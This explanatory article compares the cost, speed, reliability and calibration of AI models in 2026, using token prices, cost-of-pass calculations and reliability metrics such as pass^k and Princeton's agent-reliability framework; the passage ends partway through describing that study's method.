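# Intelligence per dollar: trading off cost, speed, reliability and calibration in deployed AI models

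## What intelligence per dollar means and who aims for it

Intelligence per dollar is a loose measure of how much useful work an AI model does for the money spent on it. In 2026, several companies that build and sell these models made it a stated aim, alongside the older aim of having the most capable model. The measure has no agreed unit, and a cheap answer may still be late, wrong, or confidently wrong. Anyone choosing or tuning a model with this aim therefore has to trade off cost, speed, reliability and calibration.

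### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually a few letters or a short word each, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Providers charge by the million tokens for inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer. The published rate, or list price, is higher for output (everything the model writes) than for input (everything it reads). A third, much lower rate applies to cached input, which is text the provider processed in an earlier request and kept. List prices do not show what the computation costs the provider.

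Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) calculated the bill for one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens at the prices of 10 November 2026. It was $0.20 with OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna, $4 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, $8 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $16 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Output made up a sixth of the tokens but half of each bill. The comparison covers only prices, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Luna could do the job. The same document can also come to a different number of tokens in different models.

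Recent models generate working text before they answer, and providers bill for it as part of the output. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this text a model produces. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has five effort levels, from low to max, and runs at high by default. More effort generally increases latency, the time a user waits for either the first token or the finished answer.

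The harness is the software around the model: its standing instructions, tools, memory and rules for retrying after a failure. It can greatly affect how well the model performs. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after changes to how the harness retained reasoning and managed context. The model itself did not change, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens.

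Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, and grants or refuses a refund.

- **Cost** is everything the shop spends to get refund requests settled, including the wages of staff who repair the assistant's mistakes.
- **Speed** is how long the customer waits for a decision.
- **Reliability** is how consistently the assistant decides correctly when the same request comes twice or in different words, and how bad its mistakes are when it makes them.
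- **Calibration** is the match between the assistant's stated confidence and its record: of the decisions it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

A model can easily be reliable without being well calibrated. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100 but always claims to be certain, its confidence doesn't help the staff find the five wrong answers.

### How the phrase became a goal

Prices were falling before "intelligence per dollar" became a slogan. The price of a model that could score 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by PYMNTS and Libnanews. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a large dataset of benchmark running costs and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly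 five to ten a year. It also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had depended on more expensive models, so a buyer who always wants the best performance available may not save any money.

Semafor reported on 12 June 2026 that Anthropic's new Fable model cost about 50 times as much per token as V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that some customers had cut their spending by up to 95% by keeping the expensive models for complex tasks. A few days earlier, the investor Tomasz Tunguz had noticed that Microsoft now included average token use in a table of a new model's scores. The model did well on coding with about a third of the tokens used by a small Anthropic model. Tunguz (2026) thought the table gave buyers the answer to their only question, "what is my intelligence per dollar?"

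In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (17 July 2026), finance chief Sarah Friar proposed "Useful Intelligence per Dollar" as a measure for business customers and broke it into four questions.

1. **Is AI completing work that matters?** Friar advised companies to start with a single workflow and to define what "done" means there: a customer's issue resolved, say, or a code change that passes its tests.
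2. **What does each successful task cost?** This is all spending on the work, staff time and retries included, divided by the number of tasks that met the quality bar.
3. **Can people depend on the result?** Here a company counts how many results were ready to use, how many needed correction, and how many a person had to take over and finish.
4. **Does each AI dollar produce more value as usage grows?** To answer it, a company follows the same workflow over time and checks whether completed work grows faster than total cost while quality holds.

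Friar asks separate questions about cost and reliability, and includes speed as time that a better model may save, but leaves out calibration. Friar came closest to it in remarking that work should be "escalated appropriately". Two weeks later the company again left it out, listing "intelligence, speed, reliability, and cost" as what a customer has to balance. The omission matters for the third question because the refund shop can sort last month's decisions into Friar's three groups only after somebody has checked them. A calibrated assistant would indicate beforehand which ones to check. An assistant that never hands over a case will look dependable until the shop finds the wrong refunds in its accounts.

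Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published his own version on 29 July in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*. Suleyman (2026) gave the aim as the best performance per token and the "best real customer outcome per dollar invested". He argued that a firm should pick its point on the curve that relates performance to cost, and that most tasks don't need a frontier generalist model because a smaller one tuned for a particular product can do as well. In his examples from Microsoft's software, an in-house image model in PowerPoint cut the cost of graphics processors by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and a voice model for call centres cut it by up to 89%. For Excel, Microsoft trained a small model to perform comparably to GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, and it can run on older chips. Another system, for security work, uses its largest models only for the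 hardest tenth of tasks. Microsoft made all these measurements on its own products, and the "up to" figures are best cases.

### What the companies sell

OpenAI sells tokens to developers and subscriptions to everyone else. Friar said openly that this business benefits when work gets cheaper, because more tasks become worth doing, adoption grows, and the revenue pays for further research and data centres. Her fourth question fits this account well, since in it she invites customers to judge AI by what happens as they use more of it.

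The second question helps OpenAI in a different way. By July, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), cheap Chinese models with freely downloadable weights had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to prove that their own were worth the extra money. A company in that position would rather customers compare cost per finished task than price per token, because an expensive model that succeeds at the first attempt can cost less per task. The argument suits OpenAI, but it isn't wrong. Peter Gostev of Arena AI similarly said in The News International's *AI's new metric* that a model with cheap tokens may become expensive if it has to do the task several times.

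Microsoft has a different interest because it puts AI inside products such as Excel and PowerPoint and pays for the processors itself. Any savings on them increase its own margin unless it lowers its prices. Suleyman also wanted every model in a product to be replaceable, because any one of them could become unavailable after a security incident, a business dispute or a geopolitical shift. This is sensible engineering, and it would also make Microsoft less dependent on outside suppliers such as OpenAI, whose GPT-5.4 does the hardest work in the security system that Suleyman described.

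### The price cuts of 2026

List prices fell steeply between June and November. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) dates the changes up to September. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens ($5/$30), and the small GPT-5.6 Luna at $1/$6. On 30 July it cut Luna to $0.20/$1.20 and the mid-range Terra by a fifth, to $2/$12, and on 21 August it lowered Sol to $4/$20 for three months. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol at $2/$10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10/$0.50. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day at $4/$20, compared with $5/$25 for Opus 5 in July. Prices for the most capable models fell later. On 1 September, Anthropic kept Fable at $10/$50 but cut the rate for cached input from $1 to $0.25, and on 9 November it priced Fable 5.2 at $8/$40. On 17 November, OpenAI also charged $8/$40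 for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $10/$50 for GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at an introductory $2/$10, due to double on 1 December.

OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the software that serves it, which lowered the cost of serving by 20%, and had raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. Together, those gains would make a token roughly 30% cheaper. Luna's price fell by 80%, so other savings, a thinner margin or both must account for the rest. Woolf thought it reasonable to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other, and he saw no loss of quality in the cheaper models. He also cited data from Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many models, showing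 that the cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level while total spending rose.

### Who can change what

Three parties make the decisions, and they control different things. The lab that trains the model can change all four quantities. Training affects how often the model is right, how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how many tokens it uses, while the lab's serving software largely determines speed. The lab also decides which settings others can change. GPT-6.2 Sol accepts effort levels from low to max, and Fable 5.2 uses high effort by default, but customers cannot save money by turning reasoning off in either model.

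A product team takes a finished model, builds a harness around it and picks the defaults. Amazon's Alexa+ team, for example, was sending more of the voice assistant's traffic to Amazon's own models than to Anthropic's better, more expensive ones, according to The News International, which cited internal documents seen by reporters. Shifting traffic between models changes both cost and speed. The team can raise reliability by adding checks, retries and approval steps to the harness. It has less control over calibration, because the model's confidence is mostly set by the lab, but it can correct the confidence scores against its own records and choose the score below which a person takes over.

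The customer picks a model and often an effort level, and can sometimes pay for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price, and recommends that customers start with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. In coding, the customer may also choose the harness. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarises a talk that put the leading combinations of model and harness at over $4 per task and a cheaper one at under 50 cents. These choices directly affect cost and speed. To get more reliability, the customer has to switch models, raise the effort or pay people to check the work. The customer can measure calibration and choose a model for it, but can hardly change it.

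One company may fill several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, trains models, sets defaults in Excel and runs OpenAI's models. The roles are still worth distinguishing because the party that saves money on a cheap default may not be the one harmed by its errors. When the refund assistant wrongly rejects a valid claim, the customer loses the refund, while the shop has saved on tokens.

### The Pareto frontier

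When models are compared on several measures, often no single model is best. People usually narrow the choice with the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without being worse on another. The table gives three models' list prices in November 2026 and the scores Anthropic published for them on a coding test and a test of business workflows.

| Model | List price (input/output) | FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | AutomationBench (business workflows) |
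|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $2/$10 | 41.1% | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | 45.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | 49.1% | 51.4% |

For coding, all three models are on the frontier, because each step up in price brings a higher score. For business workflows, only Carbon is, since it is both the cheapest and the best. Google's 1 December price increase takes Carbon off the coding frontier, even though the model is unchanged, because at $4/$20 it costs the same as Opus 5.5 and scores lower. It could return to the frontier if the buyer also cared about speed and Carbon proved faster than Opus 5.5. List price is only a rough measure of cost, since models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Carbon's coding score also comes from a medium effort setting.

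Companies use the idea in their marketing. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, from September, claimed "the majority of the cost-efficiency frontier" on tests of professional work and coding. A price cut alone can put a model on the frontier. Woolf observed from OpenAI's own chart that GPT-5.6 Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro without its 80% price cut. Buyers can use the frontier only to rule options out. Whether Fable's extra 3.6 points on coding are worth twice the price of Opus depends on what a failed task costs the buyer.

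## Counting what a finished task costs

The cost of a finished task is the provider's bill plus the cost of failed attempts and of having people check and repair the results.

### The provider's bill

An agent (a model that works in steps and uses tools) usually receives the whole conversation again at every step, so most of its input qualifies for the cached rate. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol's prices per million tokens as $2 for new input, $2.50 for new input that the provider also stores, $0.20 for rereading stored text (the cached rate), and $10 for output. Storing text costs 25% more than sending it once without storing it, but the customer saves money once the model reads it a second time.

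The cost of a run is the number of tokens of each type times the price of that type, added together. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) calculated this for a coding agent at the list prices of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At low reasoning effort, the tokens and cost were split by token type as follows.

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
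| Share of spending | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |

Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. The shares in the table imply a rate of about $0.30 per million cached input tokens and an average of about $1 per million tokens of all kinds. Charging all the input at the full $3 would make the same run look 3.4 times as expensive.

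Such mistakes are easy to make because records of cache use are incomplete. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a comparison of agents that analyse data, had cache records for OpenAI's models but not for Google's Gemini or for GLM, a Chinese model, so its costs for those two are upper bounds.

The output total normally includes reasoning tokens, so adding them separately would count them twice. More reasoning can also raise input costs. When the coding agent ran at max effort, cached input rose from 26.8% to 37.6% of spending, while output still accounted for half.

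Tools may have their own fees. *PCF All The Way Down* leaves out charges per call, such as those for web searches, so a shop whose refund assistant uses a paid address check would have to add that fee. Tools also add token costs, because their results go back to the model as input. Orchestration, in which several agents share a task, can add much more. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, it multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4, depending on how the models behaved.

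The cost of a finished task should also include crashed runs. *WorkFactory* (2026) averages the cost of each task's completed runs and then averages across tasks, leaving out runs that ended in an execution error. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a deployer still has to pay for whatever the agent used before it crashed.

### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined cost and success in a single formula:

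**cost-of-pass = average cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds**

If a model succeeds with probability R, it needs 1/R attempts on average to get its first success. At 50% that is two attempts, and at 90% it is about 1.1. Multiplying this number by the cost of each attempt gives the cost-of-pass, which is infinite for a model that never succeeds.

Suppose model A costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while model B costs $0.30 and succeeds 90% of the time. A's cost-of-pass is $0.10 and B's is $0.33, so B looks more than three times as expensive.

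The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a second attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the first. This often isn't true. Model A may settle every refund request that comes with an order number and none that comes without one. If the shop tries each request once and gives up on the failures, it still pays $0.10 per success, but half its customers get no answer, and retrying won't help them. Erol and colleagues partly address this by calculating the cost-of-pass separately for each problem, so an unsolvable problem has an infinite cost instead of being hidden in an average. They estimated success rates by running each model eight times on up to 128 problems per dataset.

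Even when attempts are independent, the cost of finishing a task can vary widely around the average. At a 50% success rate, one task in eight is still unfinished after three tries. Two models with the same cost-of-pass can therefore differ greatly in their risk of a long, expensive run, a limitation that Erol and colleagues acknowledge.

They also define a "frontier" cost-of-pass, which for each problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and a human expert. They assume the expert is practically always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is the wage multiplied by the time taken. In a small test on 16 customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, they put a call-centre worker's wage at $20.59 an hour and the time at six minutes per task, which makes the worker's cost $2.06 per task. Adding OpenAI's GPT-4o as an alternative to the worker lowered the average frontier cost-of-pass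 to $1.22, and adding all nine models lowered it to $0.73.

A real call centre would probably save less than this. The frontier is calculated by choosing the cheapest option for each task after the success rates are known, whereas a manager has to assign a task before seeing how it turns out. The average also leaves out the cost of checking answers, even though somebody has to notice a failure before the model can try again.

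### Adding review and rework

Checking costs little when good automatic tests exist, as they do for some code, but a refund decision usually needs a person to read the complaint. If every attempt needs a review, the cost per finished task becomes (cost of attempt + cost of review) ÷ success rate. A $2 review reverses which of the two models is cheaper.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $0.05 | $0.30 |
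| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per success, tokens only | $0.10 | $0.33 |
| Cost per success with $2 of review | $4.10 | $2.56 |

A is worse here because staff have to review its failures too. They review two attempts for each success with A, and 1.1 with B. B becomes cheaper once a review costs more than about $0.26, which is 46 seconds of work at the call-centre wage. So for most work that a person has to read, the success rate will matter more than the price of tokens.

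It may also be that neither model is worth using. At the same wage, $2 pays for almost six minutes of review. The worker could do the task alone in about the same time, at a cost of $2.06. Model B is cheaper than the worker only if a review takes less than about four and a half minutes.

Staff may prefer to fix a failed result themselves instead of asking the model again. The expected cost per task is then the cost of one attempt and one review, plus the cost of a repair multiplied by the failure rate. If review takes one minute and a repair costs $2.06, B costs $0.85 per task and A costs $1.42. The repair figure should be higher if correcting a bad answer takes longer than starting afresh, which can happen when the mistake is hard to find in a long document. Wrong results that reviewers miss add a further cost, the price of error, which needs its own estimate.

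Better models do not remove these items. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 17 November 2026 in which the research organisation gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee. A company with similar work should therefore budget for corrections whichever model it buys.

Spending more tokens to avoid failures doesn't always lower the cost of a success either. Erol and colleagues asked models each question three or four times and took the majority answer, but this did not lower the frontier cost-of-pass on any of their six datasets. Having models refine their own answers lowered it on two, including by 24.9% on hard science questions. These results count only the cost of tokens per success. Erol and colleagues note that paying for several votes could still be worthwhile where a mistake is expensive.

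### Why token prices mislead

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to use more tokens than closed models on similar tasks. This offsets part of the saving from their lower prices per token.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went in the other direction. Its list price is 20% below that of Opus 5, but Anthropic claims it costs 40% less to run. If the mix of input, cached input and output stayed the same, that claim implies the model uses about 25% fewer tokens (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60). A change in the mix, such as shorter answers, could produce the same saving. Customers with different tasks may save more or less than 40%.

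Claude Fable 5.1 cost more per task than Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's tests, although no rate rose and the cached rate was cut in September from $1 to $0.25. It must have used more tokens, or more of the expensive kinds. For the coding agent's token mix above, the cut alone would have lowered the bill by a fifth, so Fable 5.1 would have needed about a quarter more tokens just to cost as much as Fable 5.

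A model with a higher price per token can also cost less in total. Epoch AI compared models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Reaching that score took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, because the later model's tokens were nearly three times as expensive.

A buyer who compares models only on cost per task may choose one that is cheap because it does little work. *Same Context, Different Agents* grouped models by behaviour. Those it called investigators cost $1.97 per task on average, while those that answered prematurely cost $0.18 and those that stopped early cost $0.15.

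### How public tests measure cost per task

Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize publish widely used measures of spending per task. Artificial Analysis runs models through its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, and calculates the cost of the tokens they use. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, publishes each system's score beside its average cost per task. Both averages include failed tasks, so neither is a cost per successful task. A buyer also can't get a cost-of-pass by dividing the Artificial Analysis cost per task by the index score, because that score isn't a success rate.

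Reasoning effort can greatly change the cost of a finished task. At a high setting, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI in 2024, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as an example of how expensive testing has become. But low effort can end up costing more if failed attempts have to be retried. On one of the five coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given only the original bug description succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% of the time at high effort. With more structured descriptions it succeeded almost always, so a clearer request would have been another way to avoid retries on that task.

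Artificial Analysis lists the effort setting beside most results, and these settings differ. In July, for instance, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol at max and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at high. In its ranking of coding agents, the models also ran in different harnesses: Sol in OpenAI's Codex, Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and Grok in Grok Build. A difference in cost between two entries may come from the harness as much as from the model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 show.

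Costs from different versions of an index are not comparable. If a new version contains longer tasks, every model will cost more per task even at unchanged prices. Tracking a model's cost over time requires results from the same index version, at the same effort level and in the same harness.

### Points per dollar

The table ranks models by score divided by cost, using Artificial Analysis's figures from July 2026. The last column subtracts 50 from every score before dividing, as if the useful range of the index started there.

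| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Points per dollar | Points above 50 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | $0.21 | 243 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 54 | $0.31 | 174 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 | 61 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | $1.04 | 57 | 8.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 | 22 | 3.6 |

Luna leads by a wide margin in the first ranking and comes fourth in the second. Neither ranking is more correct, because the index has no natural zero. The value of a point also depends on the task. Fable 5 scores one point higher than Sol and costs $1.71 more per task. The extra money is wasted if both models can do the job, but well spent if only Fable 5 can.

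Ratios of this kind also favour very cheap, weak models. A model that scored 5 and cost a hundredth of a cent per task would get 50,000 points per dollar, more than any model in the table. Cost-of-pass is less prone to this because it counts successes on a defined task, but it has the same weakness on multiple-choice tests. Erol and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, guess at random on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real entry, which included the cost of a human expert for questions the model couldn't answer.

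Proposed remedies include leaving out models that guess, charging for failures, or counting a success only when the model is right several times in a row. Another is to shuffle the answer options and require the same answer each time. Including a realistic cost for checking answers would also help. With four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time, so at $2 per review each correct answer would cost $8.

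### How fast prices are falling

The price of a given level of performance is falling fast, according to the most-cited estimates. Epoch AI found across six benchmarks that the price of matching an earlier model's performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the performance level. It warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

Gundlach and colleagues got their much lower figure of five to ten times by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the cheapest prices available at the time, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of a run changed over time at a given score, keeping only models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score. The table gives the yearly factor by which prices fell, with 90% confidence intervals.

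| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Price points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The coding data are too sparse to establish that prices fell at all. This is a serious gap for buyers, since coding agents are among the heaviest users of tokens. The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the best group of scores but only 1.7-fold for the worst.

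Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year. Both trends can hold because the best models are larger and reason for longer. Ord estimates that the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. Redwood Research argues that bills have risen because models now complete longer tasks, and that the cost relative to human labour has not increased. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks that they complete half the time. If that 3% covers a single attempt, retrying until the first success would raise it to about 6%, excluding the cost of any review.

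Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token of a given capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). A five- to tenfold drop each year would be a fall of 80% to 90%. Zhu estimated the price of a given capability each month from 21,024 list prices and a capability score for each model, fitted to results from many benchmarks. Economists call this a hedonic index. A simpler index that tracked the price of each existing model fell by only 7% a year, because companies rarely cut the prices of older models and instead sold better ones at similar prices.

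Several differences help explain the gap between the two studies. Gundlach and colleagues price a whole run, so a model that reaches the same score with fewer tokens counts as cheaper, while in Zhu's main index it doesn't. They also focus on the best deals, whereas Zhu covers the whole market. That focus can't be the full explanation, since even the prices of the cheapest models in the top quarter of capability fell by only about 57% a year in Zhu's data. The dates also matter, because Zhu's index fell only in 2025 and then stayed roughly flat until July 2026, just before the largest price cuts of that year.

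Zhu's estimate of the annual decline ranges from 29% to 59% across several reasonable ways of measuring capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the gaps between them, which roughly halved the estimated decline under two of the three methods. Points per dollar also depends on those gaps, so it has the same problem.

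Zhu's data can't show whether a completed task has become cheaper, which is what a buyer most wants to know. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, included a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew in November. The estimates range from a fall to a rise depending on the method, and all the intervals include zero. The main problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

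The withdrawal therefore doesn't contradict Epoch AI, which reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. That estimate tracks the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance across models, effort settings and token budgets. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's frontier. A company can avoid much of this uncertainty for its own work by recording tokens, staff time and successes each month on the same kind of task.

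### Price and the cost of serving

All these studies use list prices, which may be far from what customers pay or what providers spend. Large customers negotiate undisclosed discounts, and Zhu found one model being sold at three different prices when it came out. The provider's cost of serving a token depends on its chips, its software and how busy its machines are. A price can fall without any change in that cost, for instance if the provider accepts a loss to win customers.

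The prices of open-weight models are a rough guide to serving costs, because any company with suitable hardware can offer these models and competition should keep prices fairly close to cost. On the AIME mathematics problems, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 11.7-fold a year across all models but 4.7-fold among open-weight ones. They attribute part of the difference to competition reducing margins on closed models, but the intervals for the two estimates overlap, so the size of that effect is uncertain. They also divided the open-weight decline by the improvement in hardware, which lowers costs by about 30% a year, and got a roughly threefold yearly gain from better models and software.

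For someone who buys through a provider, the cost of a task depends on the provider's price, not on the provider's cost of serving the model. The serving cost still helps the buyer judge whether a low price will last. A low price can last if it comes from better software, but an introductory price like Gemini 4 Carbon's is temporary.

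## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Cost-of-pass depends on an average success rate, and two agents with the same average can need very different amounts of supervision. Suppose the refund shop tests two agents, and each gets 90% of its decisions right. The erratic agent has a one-in-ten chance of failing each time it handles a request. The steady agent always fails on requests in a foreign currency, which make up a tenth of the total, and gets the rest right. If the shop runs each request five times, the erratic agent will on average get about 59% of the requests (0.9⁵) right all five times, while the steady agent will get 90%.

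The steady agent is much cheaper to supervise once the shop knows where it fails. Out of 1,000 requests, staff can handle the 100 in foreign currency themselves for $206 (at $2.06 each) and leave the rest unreviewed. The erratic agent's mistakes could be anywhere, so catching them all means reviewing all 1,000 decisions for $2,000 (at $2 each). The erratic agent is also easier to cheat. If a false claim has a one-in-ten chance of being approved, a customer who submits it five times has a 41% chance of getting the money.

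### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures distinguish these agents. **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and **pass^k** is the probability that all k succeed.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Steady agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |

pass@k suits work such as coding, where automatic tests can pick out the one good attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work in which every customer needs the right result.

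To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and averages these formulas across tasks:

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

**pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, there are ten groups of three runs, and four of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and estimates made this way are too high on average.

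Real agents fall between the erratic agent and the steady one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, an open-weight coding model, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%, while both would have been 34.4% if it had failed the same tasks every time. Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a narrower spread, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding test, models' pass^3 scores were a third to a half of their pass@3 scores.

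A deployer can learn more by looking at individual tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never. Only those it sometimes solves are worth retrying. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, includes a category of tasks that required the agent to divert the work. Eleven of 13 agents solved none of these tasks three times in a row, and the failures recurred across attempts.

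pass@k can also tempt a developer into too much optimism. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 shows that the model can find solutions that it doesn't find consistently, which is a reason to try further training. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after that training.

### The Princeton framework

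pass^k still mixes accuracy with consistency, since an agent can score badly by being erratic or just by being weak. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate the two. Their paper, from Princeton University and published at the machine-learning conference ICML, borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics between them.

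- **Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness** is how well it keeps working when the wording, the tools or the data formats change.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety** is how rarely it breaks rules and how little harm results when it does.

The main consistency metric is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, then:

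**outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² across tasks**

A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed. The erratic agent has p = 0.9 on every task, so it scores 0.8², or 0.64. The steady agent has p = 1 on most tasks and p = 0 on the others, so it scores 1 on every task.

An agent that fails every task also scores 1 for outcome consistency, so the metric is only useful alongside accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 66.5% accuracy has 0.69. An agent can also behave consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found 61 cases in which a model took nearly the same steps every time on a hard question, and the scoring marked 52 of them as incorrect.

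The number of runs also affects the score. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. Scores are therefore comparable only when tests use the same number of runs.

Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between successful runs of the same task. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

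**resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)**

If the refund assistant's cost has a standard deviation equal to 50% of its mean, and its response time has one equal to 30% of its mean, the average is 0.4 and the score is e^−0.4, or 0.67. Trajectory consistency, the third part of consistency, compares which actions the agent takes in each run and in what order. The overall consistency score gives the three parts equal weight.

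Robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

**robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy**

Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness separately for faults in tools, changes in data formats and reworded instructions, then average the three. An agent whose accuracy drops from 90% to 72% when customers reword their instructions has a prompt robustness of 0.8 (72/90). An agent whose accuracy drops from 30% to 27% scores 0.9 (27/30), although it fails almost three-quarters of the time.

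The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety kept separate. Predictability is measured by the Brier score, which compares stated confidence with results.

### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which general assistants have to browse the web, run code and read files. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They left out the other 24 because another team had found errors in them.

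Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero for non-reasoning models. They also tried five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate tests, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 20% and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the record for broken rules.

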